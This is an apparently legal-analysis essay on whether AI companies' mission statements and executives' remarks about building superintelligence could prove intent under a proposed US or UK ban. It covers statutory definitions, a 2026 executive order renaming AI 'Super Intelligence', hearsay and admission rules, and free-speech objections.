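Microsoft came to superintelligence late, partly because its agreement with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and had capped the size of the models it could train. Once free of those limits, it formed the MAI Superintelligence Team, led by Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI. On 6 November 2025, Suleyman wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that "we're working towards Humanist Superintelligence", which he described as advanced AI that always works in the service of people (Suleyman, 2025).

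Suleyman put more limits than Zuckerberg or Sutskever on what his company aimed to build. He defined superintelligence in general as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, but said Microsoft wanted systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and lack a high degree of autonomy. His main example was medical diagnosis, where he wrote that Microsoft's system had solved 85% of a set of difficult published cases, while human doctors managed about 20% at most. Such a system could far outperform every doctor and still fall outside a law about systems that outperform people in most domains.

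Both sides could quote Suleyman's post. He denied that Microsoft was building "an ill-defined and ethereal superintelligence", but ended by saying of his humanist version that "it's the superintelligence we're going to build". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as calling acceleration at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

His candour would create more legal risk under a law that punished recklessness. He wrote that nobody he had met, in any company or research group, had "a reassuring answer" to the question of how to guarantee that superintelligence is safe. If Microsoft's systems turned out less limited than he had promised, the company could hardly claim it had been unaware of the danger.

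Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, attached no such limits. On 24 September 2025, at the company's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou, he said that AGI was certain but only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, which would improve itself and surpass people in every respect. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, so it is in a position to pursue that goal.

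Wu was speaking Chinese, and published English versions differ, so a lawyer would need a careful translation before relying on his exact verbs. It is also unclear whether "the ultimate goal" meant Alibaba's goal or that of AI research in general. He said that Alibaba's cloud business would raise the energy use of its data centres tenfold between 2022 and 2032 to prepare for the age of superintelligence. A company that rents out computers might prepare for that age without building superintelligence itself, though Alibaba also trains AI models.

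### Missions that avoid both words

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all train models that compete with OpenAI's, and none of them names AGI or superintelligence in its formal mission. Google DeepMind says its mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". "Build" is as strong as any verb Zuckerberg uses, but "AI" covers everything from a spam filter to a superintelligence. The company was more specific in April 2025, when it published a long paper on AGI safety and said it was "exploring the frontiers of AGI", which suggests something between studying AGI and building it.

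Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its corporate purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, it described its mission as being to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". OpenAI's charter also uses the verb "ensure", which can describe overseeing a technology without building it. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, made clear in the same document that it was building the technology itself. It acknowledged that the technology was potentially dangerous and described developing it as a bet that safety-minded companies should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway.

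Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In an October 2024 essay, he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. That may be closer to a statutory definition of superintelligence than anything in Zuckerberg's letter, although Amodei was mostly forecasting what such AI could do for the world rather than setting out a plan for the company.

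Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, announced itself on 12 July 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe", which doesn't mention AGI. Two days later, Musk said in an online discussion that the company's goal was to build a good AGI, so a prosecutor would start with the discussion and largely ignore the stated mission.

The table below gives the wording for each company, with quotation marks around original words.

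| Speaker | Verb | Object | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg to Meta staff, in Fortune | "build towards" | "personal superintelligence for everyone" | none | 30 June 2025 |
| Zuckerberg's letter for Meta | "bring"; "building" | "personal superintelligence" | care over risks and open-sourcing | 30 July 2025 |
| Zuckerberg's essay for Meta | "is building" | "personal superintelligence" | directors approve safety criteria for releases | 10 August 2026 |
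| Safe Superintelligence | has "one goal" | "a safe superintelligence" | safety "always remains ahead" | 19 June 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence, with NVIDIA | has "one goal" | "a safe superintelligence" | only the word "safe" | 27 July 2026 |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | "working towards" | "Humanist Superintelligence" | limited autonomy; people stay in control | 6 November 2025 |
| Wu, Alibaba | the ultimate goal is to develop (translated) | superintelligence that improves itself | none | 24 September 2025 |
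| Google DeepMind | "build" | "AI" | "responsibly" | undated mission page |
| Anthropic, corporate purpose | "development and maintenance" | "advanced AI" | "responsible" | in use by 2023 |
| Anthropic, Claude's constitution | "ensure" | the world's transition "through transformative AI" | "safely" | January 2026 |
| xAI | understand | "the true nature of the universe" | none | 12 July 2023 |

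## Whether the company's word means what the law forbids

Zuckerberg, Sutskever and Suleyman have each said their company intends to build superintelligence. But a chief executive and a legislator can use that word for different machines. A statement proves a prohibited purpose only if the speaker meant the kind of machine the law bans, so a court would have to work out what the speaker meant and compare it with the definition in the statute.

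American courts follow a statute's own definition of a term even when it differs from everyday usage. Federal gun law, for example, defines "firearm" to include silencers and exclude antique guns, mostly those made before 1899. Under that law, a convicted felon admits a crime if he tells a friend he has "no guns, only a silencer," but not if he says he owns "a few firearms" and they are all Civil War muskets.

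The speaker doesn't need to have had the statute in mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew about the features of his rifle that made it a machine gun, but not that he knew the law classed it as one. By the same reasoning, a prosecutor would have to show that a company was trying to build a system with the features listed in the ban, whatever the company called it.

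### The definitions side by side

| Source | Term | How capable the system must be | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | AGI | "outperform humans" | "most economically valuable work" |
| Zuckerberg's 2025 letter for Meta | personal superintelligence | no standard given | helping its owner with goals and relationships |
| US bill, early summary by Sanders and Casar | artificial superintelligence | "match or exceed" human performance | "a broad range of domains or tasks" |
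| US bill as introduced, according to Stan | artificial superintelligence | beats human performance | most domains or tasks |
| US bill, alternative definition | artificial superintelligence | able to plan and carry out the act | the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
| UK bill | superintelligent AI | able to cause "serious damage" to national security | overcoming "relevant human authorities" |

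The AGI in OpenAI's charter comes close to what the American bill would ban as superintelligence. The charter's "outperform" means much the same as the bill's "exceed", but they apply to different tasks. The charter covers economically valuable work, much of which is physical, such as nursing and bricklaying, while the bill covers cognitive performance. A system could therefore beat people in most cognitive domains, and be illegal under the bill, but fall short of OpenAI's AGI because it could not do enough physical work. OpenAI could reply that a few large occupations account for much of the economy's value, so a system might outperform people at most valuable work without doing so in most domains.

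As the table shows, the bar seems to have risen between the drafters' early summary and the introduced bill, from matching people to beating them. Cappelletti and Roll Call both wrote "exceeds" in their reports on the introduced bill. Press summaries are a poor guide to either version, however, since the trade publication MeriTalk had already described the early proposal as a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence".

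One of Altman's statements shows how much the change in wording matters. In *Three Observations*, a blog post of February 2025, he wrote that by AGI OpenAI generally meant "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Under the early wording this is close to an admission, because a system at human level matches people, and many fields are a broad range. It does not meet the later wording, because a system at human level does not exceed people, and "many" fields may be fewer than most.

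A prosecutor could argue that software with human-level reasoning still exceeds human performance because it works faster than people and can run as thousands of copies. For example, a system might reason like a good accountant but finish a month's accounts in a minute. The argument would depend largely on whether "performance" includes speed, and on whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist.

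Even legislators do not distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Another Senate bill, reproduced on congress.wiki, defines AGI as systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", which is nearly the same as Sanders and Casar's first definition of superintelligence. A company would also gain little by avoiding both words, since Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" fits their later wording better than Altman's sentence does.

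Sutskever's "superintelligent 15-year-old" might not beat people in most domains until it had learned its jobs. But the early summary also covered any system that "can easily be modified" to reach the standard. If learning on the job counts as modification, the system Sutskever described would have been illegal from the start.

### Systems that could overpower people

No company says it wants to build a system that can destroy or disempower humanity, so a mission statement will almost never match the wording of the American bill's alternative definition. But that definition depends on what a system can do, and a company may have said that the system it is building would be able to do those things.

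OpenAI came close to saying this in July 2023, when Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike announced a research programme called Superalignment. They wrote that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", using the word that later appeared in the bill. Eighteen months later, Altman named superintelligence as OpenAI's aim.

The warning's value as evidence depends partly on how the Model Penal Code defines purpose. A person acts purposely with respect to a result only if they aim at it. For a circumstance, they need only be aware of it, or believe or hope that it exists. A man who buys a car he knows is stolen therefore acts purposely with respect to the theft, even though he would probably prefer a car that wasn't stolen. If a court treated the power to disempower humanity as a circumstance, meaning a feature of the machine being built, a company's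 belief that its machine would have that power could be enough. If the court treated it as a result, the prosecutor would have to show that the company wanted it. "Could lead to" would be weak evidence either way, since it expresses a possibility rather than a belief.

Some statements about narrow systems would matter more under the UK bill, because its definition also rests on a dangerous capability. A program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers might be able to "circumvent" or "render ineffective" the authorities who protect a power grid. Suleyman's promise to keep Microsoft's systems specialised would help the company under the American test, which compares systems with human performance, but it would not answer a charge based on that kind of capability.

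### The branding defence

A company's lawyers might refuse to compare its word with the statute's and argue that "superintelligence" was a brand. Companies use the word because it attracts customers, helps recruit scarce researchers from other employers, and reassures investors that vast spending will produce results. Meta used it to name a division that also makes a chatbot for WhatsApp. Microsoft's main example of its own version of superintelligence was medical diagnosis. If the word can cover both, the lawyers would say, it identifies no particular machine, and a jury cannot find beyond reasonable doubt that the company was trying to build the one the statute forbids.

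The lawyers could call on some of the industry's best-known figures for support:

- Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies declaring their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking".
- Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that he did not know what AGI or superintelligence was, and that it sounded like "a marketing term".
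- Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term".

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) that no identifiable threshold separates AGI from what comes before it. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, notes that terms such as "foundation model" and "frontier AI" often lack clear distinctions, and warns that definitions can affect whether a legal framework is enforceable. Legislators have noticed the difficulty too, and an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would have directed a government department to write its own definitions for "tiers" of AGI.

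This is a respectable defence, and for employees who work on ordinary products it may be a complete one.

### What the companies meant when they used it

The branding defence is weaker for the executives who chose the word, because they may have meant something specific by it even if the industry disagrees about its definition. A prosecutor would therefore look for places where an executive explained the term, and several executives have done so.

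Zuckerberg did not define superintelligence in his public letter of 30 July 2025, though the word "personal" in the letter suggests a friendly assistant. On the same day he gave investors a much plainer meaning, telling them that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that "surpasses human intelligence in every way". That is a higher standard than either version of the American bill sets, so the ban would clearly cover any system that met it. Meta also told investors that day to expect capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion for the year.

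Altman's criticisms of the vocabulary also help OpenAI less than they seem to. In *Three Observations* he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and then defined it in the same sentence. When he announced in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning to superintelligence, he added "in the true sense". That phrase makes sense only if he knew that people used the word loosely and wanted readers to know that he was not.

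Sutskever's present company, Safe Superintelligence, has published no definition of superintelligence, but he co-wrote a description of it in May 2023, while still at OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence*, he, Altman and Brockman wrote that within ten years AI might conceivably "exceed expert skill level in most domains". This is nearly the wording that Stan reports from the bill, except that "expert" sets a higher bar. Safe Superintelligence opened thirteen months later, and a jury could reasonably infer that Sutskever still meant the same thing by the word.

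OpenAI also made plans based on that forecast. It promised its Superalignment programme 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work out how people could control systems much cleverer than themselves. Committing that much of its scarcest resource is strong evidence that OpenAI meant a real technology and wasn't just using a slogan. The defence would answer that OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the programme. That may show that OpenAI cared less about controlling superintelligence than it had said, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI had stopped expecting to build it.

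Contracts are a less reliable source of definitions. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profit. This shows that the companies could define the term precisely when money depended on it. But a profit target doesn't measure cognitive performance, so the contract would do little to show that OpenAI's AGI meets a statutory definition. The defence could also cite it as proof that the term's meaning changes to suit the context.

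Meta's leaders have continued to use "superintelligence" in its demanding sense. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang was describing an outcome to avoid, so the remark doesn't prove that Meta is aiming for it, but it makes it harder for Meta to claim that the word, as used inside the company, means an assistant for everyday tasks such as baking.

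The word "superintelligence" still has meaning when a company uses it to recruit and raise money. It attracts researchers because they believe they will be working on superintelligence, and investors for much the same reason. An executive who testified that the word was only a brand would be telling both groups that they had misunderstood what they joined or invested in.

### The government's new name for AI

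Company lawyers gained a further argument on 29 September 2026, when US President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications.

Trump had explained his reason a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", Roll Call reported. He then asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". The order's stated reason is instead that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use.

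The order doesn't change what the law covers. It adopts the existing definition of AI in the US Code, published by GovInfo, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. An email spam filter fits that definition, so it now counts as "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's terminology. Wiley Rein, a Washington law firm, explains in its alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes and regulations keep their wording unless Congress or the agencies change them. The order therefore wouldn't change the meaning of a ban that has its own definition of artificial superintelligence.

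The order matters as evidence of what a speaker meant. A word is evidence of an aim only to the extent that people with the aim are more likely to use it than people without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of every 100 companies trying to build superintelligence say so, and that 10 of every 100 other AI companies use the word for effect. If the two groups are the same size, a company that uses the word is eight times as likely to be in the first group as in the second. If official usage leads 50 of every 100 other companies to adopt the word, that ratio falls to 1.6, and the word becomes much weaker evidence of the aim.

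That weakening applies only to statements made after the government changed its usage. When Sutskever named his company after superintelligence in 2024, and when Altman wrote about it in January 2025, the government was not yet using the term for ordinary AI such as spam filters. Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) wrote in *'Super Intelligence'* that the president was rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". A company cannot use the later meaning to reinterpret what its founder said two years earlier. Even Meta's essay of August 2026, in which the company said it "is building personal superintelligence", came seven weeks before the order.

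The government's new term affects some later statements more than others. A firm that offers "Super Intelligence services" in a bid for a federal contract is probably copying the government's wording, and Wiley Rein expects the term to spread to procurement documents. Nothing obliges a company to use the term in a letter to investors, however. Spelling may also help show which meaning is intended, since Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" while the order writes "Super Intelligence", but it can't help when an executive says the word aloud. A company that leaves its old mission statement on its website has presumably kept the old meaning.

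Official usage is inconsistent. Giella found that the State Department and the Department of Energy were using both terms. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models close to "the high bar of super intelligence". A company in San Francisco would therefore find it hard to argue that the older meaning had disappeared. Its lawyers might do better to cite the document Trump posted online. Stanciuc reports that six technology leaders signed it along with Trump, including Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk and Brockman, so the lawyers could say that these men had publicly accepted the government's broader usage.

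Congress could write the confusion into law. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, a deadline that Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculates as 28 November. If Congress adopted the broad meaning and later passed a ban, one federal statute could promote "Super Intelligence" while another made building "artificial superintelligence" a crime punishable by prison.

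Federal prosecutors already face a smaller version of this problem. CINA Radio's *US Justice Department To Call AI “Super Intelligence” After Trump’s Order* (2026) reports, from a memo seen by Reuters, that on 6 October the department told its staff to use the new term, "super intelligence", in most circumstances, including in court. A prosecutor following that instruction might have to call a company's lawful chatbot "super intelligence" while asking the jury to convict the company of trying to build superintelligence. The judge could tell jurors to apply only the statute's definition, but the defence would quote the prosecutor's words in its closing speech.

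## Getting a public statement admitted in court

Jurors may consider only the evidence that the judge admits, so they cannot look up a company's website on their own. In a federal trial, the judge would apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975 and the Supreme Court occasionally amends. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains the text as of December 2024.

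A prosecutor would have to show that a mission statement is relevant and genuine, and that the rule against hearsay does not exclude it. The judge could still keep it from the jury if it was likely to cause unfair prejudice. Most mission statements would be easy to get admitted, but web pages that have since changed, posts by employees and memos leaked to newspapers would be harder.

### Relevance and authenticity

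Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters in the case more or less probable. A company's charter can meet that test without proving much. When Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, he said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI be open source and stay a non-profit. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent that claim to trial, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her describing the terms as "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission". The charter made Musk's account somewhat more likely, though it did not prove that he had attached any terms. The charter would probably also be relevant in a trial about superintelligence, even though it never uses the word, because a company that wants to build AGI is more likely to want superintelligence than one that does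 not.

Rule 901 also requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the prosecutor claims it is. If a page is still online, an investigator who took a screenshot can testify that it shows that page. Since 2017 a qualified person has also been able to certify in writing that a computer system produced an accurate record, or that a copy matches the original file.

Pages that have changed are harder to get admitted. OpenAI edited its 2015 founding announcement without changing the date, so a printout of today's page would not prove the original wording. The usual source for old pages is the Wayback Machine, the non-profit Internet Archive's collection of stored copies. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York accepted such copies after an Internet Archive employee explained how the system worked. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another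 appeals court held that a judge could not simply assume an archived page was accurate. Under Rule 1007, a prosecutor could also prove the old wording from OpenAI's own testimony or written statements.

A prosecutor who offers a social media post as evidence has to connect the account to its supposed author. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), an appeals court threw out a conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the defendant created the profile page that had his name and photograph on it. A researcher's post about AI would often be easier to authenticate, since colleagues may have replied to it or discussed it with the researcher at work.

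### Statements by a party to the case

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. Rule 801(d)(2) takes a party's own statements out of the definition of hearsay when the party's opponent offers them. In a case against a company, the hearsay rule therefore would not stop a prosecutor from offering the company's statement "We are building superintelligence" to prove that it was doing so.

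The drafters' notes to *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay* explain that an opposing party's statements are excluded from hearsay because of the adversary system, in which each side has to answer for its own words. The notes add that "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required". The speaker doesn't need firsthand knowledge, and the statement doesn't need to have been damaging when it was made. A company that published its mission when it was still lawful to build superintelligence would therefore have no hearsay objection if the statement were later used against it.

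Four parts of the rule matter most for an AI company:

- A statement that the party itself made, such as Altman's blog post in a prosecution of Altman.
- A statement that the party adopted or showed that it believed, such as an article that a company shares with the comment "this is exactly what we're doing".
- A statement by someone the party authorised to speak on the subject, such as a press officer announcing the company's plans.
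- A statement by an employee about a matter within their job, made while they still had the job.

A fifth part covers what conspirators say to advance their conspiracy.

The part about employees greatly changed cases against companies. *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions*, from a treatise on evidence, gives the example of a truck driver who causes a crash and apologises for drinking. Many courts used to exclude the apology in a case against the trucking company because the company had not authorised him to make damaging statements. Under the present rule, they admit it because driving the truck was his job. The prosecutor still needs some evidence of the speaker's role apart from the statement. A post that begins "as a researcher at Meta" doesn't prove on its own that the writer worked there.

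A company can adopt someone else's statement by staying silent, but prosecutors can't rely on this argument. If a reporter wrote that a company was building superintelligence and the company did not deny it, a prosecutor might argue that it had agreed. The drafters called this kind of inference "a fairly weak one" in criminal cases, partly because lawyers often advise their clients to say nothing.

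### A charter, a blog, a post and a leaked memo

OpenAI published its charter in its own name, so in a case against OpenAI the charter counts as the company's statement. But OpenAI has since restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose founding document names a public benefit that its directors must weigh. A 2024 amendment makes a predecessor's statement admissible against a party whose potential liability is "directly derived" from the predecessor. A federal report reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025) explains that this is fair because the successor "is standing in the shoes" of the original speaker.

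That reasoning may not fit a prosecution under a ban. If a new company is on trial for its own training run, its liability does not derive from anyone else. The prosecutor would do better to show that the new company adopted the charter, for example by keeping it on its website.

Altman's posts about superintelligence are on his personal blog, but that should not keep them out of a case against OpenAI. The rule for employees' statements depends on the subject of the statement and the speaker's job, and a chief executive's job includes setting the company's direction. His recollection of what the founders wanted in 2015 would also be admissible against OpenAI, but his thoughts on unrelated subjects such as his family would not be.

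A researcher's post about the model she is training would be admissible against her employer. Her guess about another team's project probably wouldn't be, nor would a post she wrote after resigning. In Musk's case, the judge excluded a series of posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats the posts as hearsay without discussing the rule for employees' statements.

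A prosecutor could instead call the former employee as a witness. If the witness then contradicted an earlier post, an amendment the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted in April would help the prosecutor. It is due to take effect on 1 December 2026. Under the current rule, jurors can generally use an unsworn post only to judge the witness's credibility. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that the amendment would let jurors treat the post as evidence that what it says is true.

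Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo to Meta's staff would count as Meta's statement because the rule also covers internal statements. But the public knows the memo through Fortune's report, which adds a second layer of hearsay. Rule 805 requires each layer to be admissible separately, and Fortune's report is not a statement by Meta.

The judge in Musk's case was reluctant to admit newspaper articles as evidence. In an earlier ruling, quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called them "classic hearsay". Musk later wanted to use testimony in which a former OpenAI director was questioned about a Wall Street Journal article on Altman's removal. The judge excluded the passages that quoted the article word for word, and wrote that Musk could not use "a backdoor" to introduce them. She allowed two former directors' testimony about an article in The Economist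 because they had written it.

A prosecutor could avoid the problem by obtaining Zuckerberg's memo from Meta. Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Meta would have to produce the memo in response to a valid subpoena, and an employee who received it could confirm that it was genuine. The Fortune article could still help investigators get access to the company's research records at an earlier stage, because the hearsay rule does not apply to grand juries or applications for search warrants.

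A statement admissible against a company is not automatically admissible against its co-defendants. If an engineer were a co-defendant, the judge could admit the chief executive's letter against the company and tell jurors to ignore it when considering the engineer. Admitting the letter also does not determine whose intentions count as the company's, which is an unsettled question of corporate liability.

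### Unfair prejudice

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice or confusion "substantially" outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours admission. Prejudice is unfair when evidence could lead the jury to convict for a bad reason, such as fear or dislike of the defendant. The statement "We are building superintelligence" would hurt the defence by helping to prove the charge, which is not unfair prejudice.

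Warnings about human extinction are easier to challenge. Musk's expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The judge let him testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite them. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of extinction, which he did not adopt as his own.

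OpenAI's 2023 warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction would be easier to admit against OpenAI because the company made the statement itself. But such a warning is weaker evidence of purpose than of recklessness. If the offence required purpose, a judge would have more reason to worry that the warning would frighten the jury.

### Whether a mission statement is a binding admission

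A company's mission statement is an evidentiary admission, meaning a statement made outside the case that the company may explain or contradict. A judicial admission, by contrast, is a formal concession made in the case itself, and it settles the point.

Courts hold parties strictly to their judicial admissions, as the Supreme Court did in *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010). A student group sued a California law school that had refused to recognise it. The group had signed a stipulation, or agreed statement of facts, that the school required recognised groups to accept all students. It later argued that the school applied the policy selectively, but the Court held it to the stipulation. If an AI company's lawyers stipulated that it had been trying to build a system that outperforms people in most domains, the company could not then tell the jury that "superintelligence" was only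 a brand.

A judicial admission binds a party only in the case where the party makes it, so anything OpenAI conceded in its written answers to Musk's lawsuit would be ordinary evidence in a later prosecution. The mission descriptions in OpenAI's tax returns are also ordinary evidence, even though Altman signed the returns under penalty of perjury.

*Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978) is a well-known case about an evidentiary admission. A three-year-old boy was injured near a wolf that an employee of a wolf research centre kept in his yard. The employee had not seen what happened, but he left the centre's president a note saying that the wolf had bitten a child. An appeals court held that the jury should have heard about the note. The centre could still argue that there had been no bite, as it had done successfully at the first trial.

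An AI company could rebut its mission statement in the same way. An executive could testify that he had exaggerated to attract researchers, or the company could produce research plans for more modest systems. Testifying is risky, because the prosecutor could ask the executive, while he is under oath, which of his other public statements were exaggerations.

The company could also call an expert on how the industry uses the word "superintelligence". Under Rule 704(b), an expert in a criminal case may not give an opinion on whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. But in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed an expert to testify that most drug couriers know they are carrying drugs. An expert could probably say that most companies use the word loosely, as long as the expert left the jury to decide whether this company did. The prosecutor could call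 an expert to say the opposite.

### What the defence can use

Only a party's opponent can use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce the party's statements. If Microsoft were on trial, the prosecutor could read the jury Suleyman's statement that "it's the superintelligence we're going to build". Microsoft could not normally use a separate post in which he said its systems were safe and limited as proof that they were, because that would be hearsay. If it could, any company could prepare its defence in advance by publishing reassurances. In Musk's case, the judge saw no basis for admitting a press release about a law firm's investigation of Altman's dismissal, and wrote that OpenAI could not "bolster its position" by describing how the investigation was done.

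Rule 803(3) makes a hearsay exception for statements about the speaker's present state of mind, including "motive, intent, or plan". Microsoft might be able to use it to offer a statement that it *intended* to build only specialised systems. The exception does not cover memories or beliefs offered to prove the facts remembered or believed, so it would not cover "our systems are safe" or "we never meant to build superintelligence".

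Courts differ on how far the exception covers self-serving statements. In *United States v. DiMaria* (1984), a man accused of possessing stolen cigarettes told approaching FBI agents that he had only come to buy cheap ones. An appeals court in New York held that the jury should have heard this statement and decided whether to believe it. The appeals court that covers California also considers whether the speaker had time to reflect. That factor would weigh strongly against admitting a company announcement that lawyers had spent a week revising.

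The defence can also offer statements for purposes other than proving that they are true. For example, Meta could offer technology executives' statements to show that they used "superintelligence" loosely, without asking the jury to believe what they said.

The company's most dependable protection is Federal Rule of Evidence 106. If a prosecutor introduces part of a statement, the defence can insist that the jury hear, at the same time, any other part "that in fairness ought to be considered". Courts used to disagree about whether the hearsay rule could block the missing part, but an amendment that took effect in December 2023 allows it in over a hearsay objection (John Marshall Law School, 2023). The amended rule also covers unrecorded spoken statements, which could matter for a remark at a staff meeting.

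A prosecutor who quoted Safe Superintelligence as having "one goal and one product" would therefore have to let the jury hear that the product was "a safe superintelligence". Under a ban on all superintelligence, the word "safe" would make little difference. Microsoft would gain more from a fuller quotation, because Suleyman's post also says that the company wants mostly specialised systems. Without that passage, the jury could easily misunderstand what Suleyman was promising.

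The amendment applies only where the existing fairness standard requires completion, according to the committee's note, reprinted in Carolina Academic Press' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). The defence therefore cannot use the rule to introduce every reassuring statement the company has published. A safety pledge from another year would usually fail the fairness standard, unless the prosecutor's quotation was misleading without it.

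### The free-speech objection

A company might argue that the First Amendment bars the government from using the company's mission statement against it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the general form of this argument in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Todd Mitchell had urged a group to attack a white boy, and Wisconsin law allowed a longer sentence because he had chosen the victim because of his race. The Court held unanimously that the First Amendment does not prohibit using speech "to establish the elements of a crime or to prove motive or intent".

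Mitchell had also argued that people would censor themselves if prosecutors could use their past opinions as evidence. The Court found this too speculative, because someone would have to suppress his views in case he later committed a serious crime. The worry is more realistic for AI companies. They train large models all the time, their lawyers review what they publish, and a ban would give them a reason to stop telling the public what they hope to build. But the Court did not limit the use of speech as evidence to cases without such effects, so this argument is better suited to legislators than to judges.

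The main limit comes from *Dawson v. Delaware* (1992). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, prosecutors seeking a death sentence for a white man who had murdered a white woman told the jury that he belonged to the Aryan Brotherhood, a racist prison gang. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated his rights because the evidence showed only abstract beliefs and had no connection to the murder.

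An AI researcher who belongs to an online movement that favours building superintelligence is in a similar position if the prosecutor cannot connect the membership to his work. Much of Zuckerberg's writing also gives opinions on public questions, such as who should have access to superintelligence, but "Meta is building personal superintelligence" describes a project. In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court repeated its warning from a 1947 treason case that judges should examine such evidence carefully to be sure that it was not merely lawful disagreement with the government.

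In *Whitaker v. Thompson* (2004), the D.C. Circuit applied the same principle to a product. The seller of saw palmetto, a plant extract, wanted to put on the label that it treated the symptoms of an enlarged prostate. The Food and Drug Administration said the claim showed an intent to sell the extract as a drug, which required approval. The court agreed that the agency could use the label as evidence of intent, even though selling the extract without the claim would have been lawful. Similarly, under a ban on deliberately building superintelligence, a company's aim could make an otherwise lawful data centre project illegal. The comparison is imperfect because a label makes a claim about a product on sale, while a mission statement usually describes a machine that does not exist yet.

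A law that punished companies for *announcing* that they wanted superintelligence would be much harder to defend. Judge Wynn (2026) wrote for another federal appeals court in January that the government may not imprison a person for speech outside a narrow set of unprotected categories. Under the American bill, the crime would be developing the system, and the statement would only help to prove it.

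### The English rules

A British prosecutor would probably reach a similar result under different rules. English criminal courts admit a confession against the person who made it, and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 defines "confession" to include any statement wholly or partly adverse to its maker. However, the House of Lords held in *R v Hasan* (2005) that a statement meant to help the speaker does not become a confession just because it later proves damaging. A mission statement published before a ban, when the purpose it stated was still legal, might therefore fall outside the definition.

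The Criminal Justice Act 2003 would give the prosecutor other options. It preserves older rules that admit statements about a person's intention and admissions by a defendant's agent, and it lets a judge admit other hearsay in the interests of justice. It has no direct equivalent of the American rule for employees, so a junior researcher's post would be harder to use against the company. Judges can also exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

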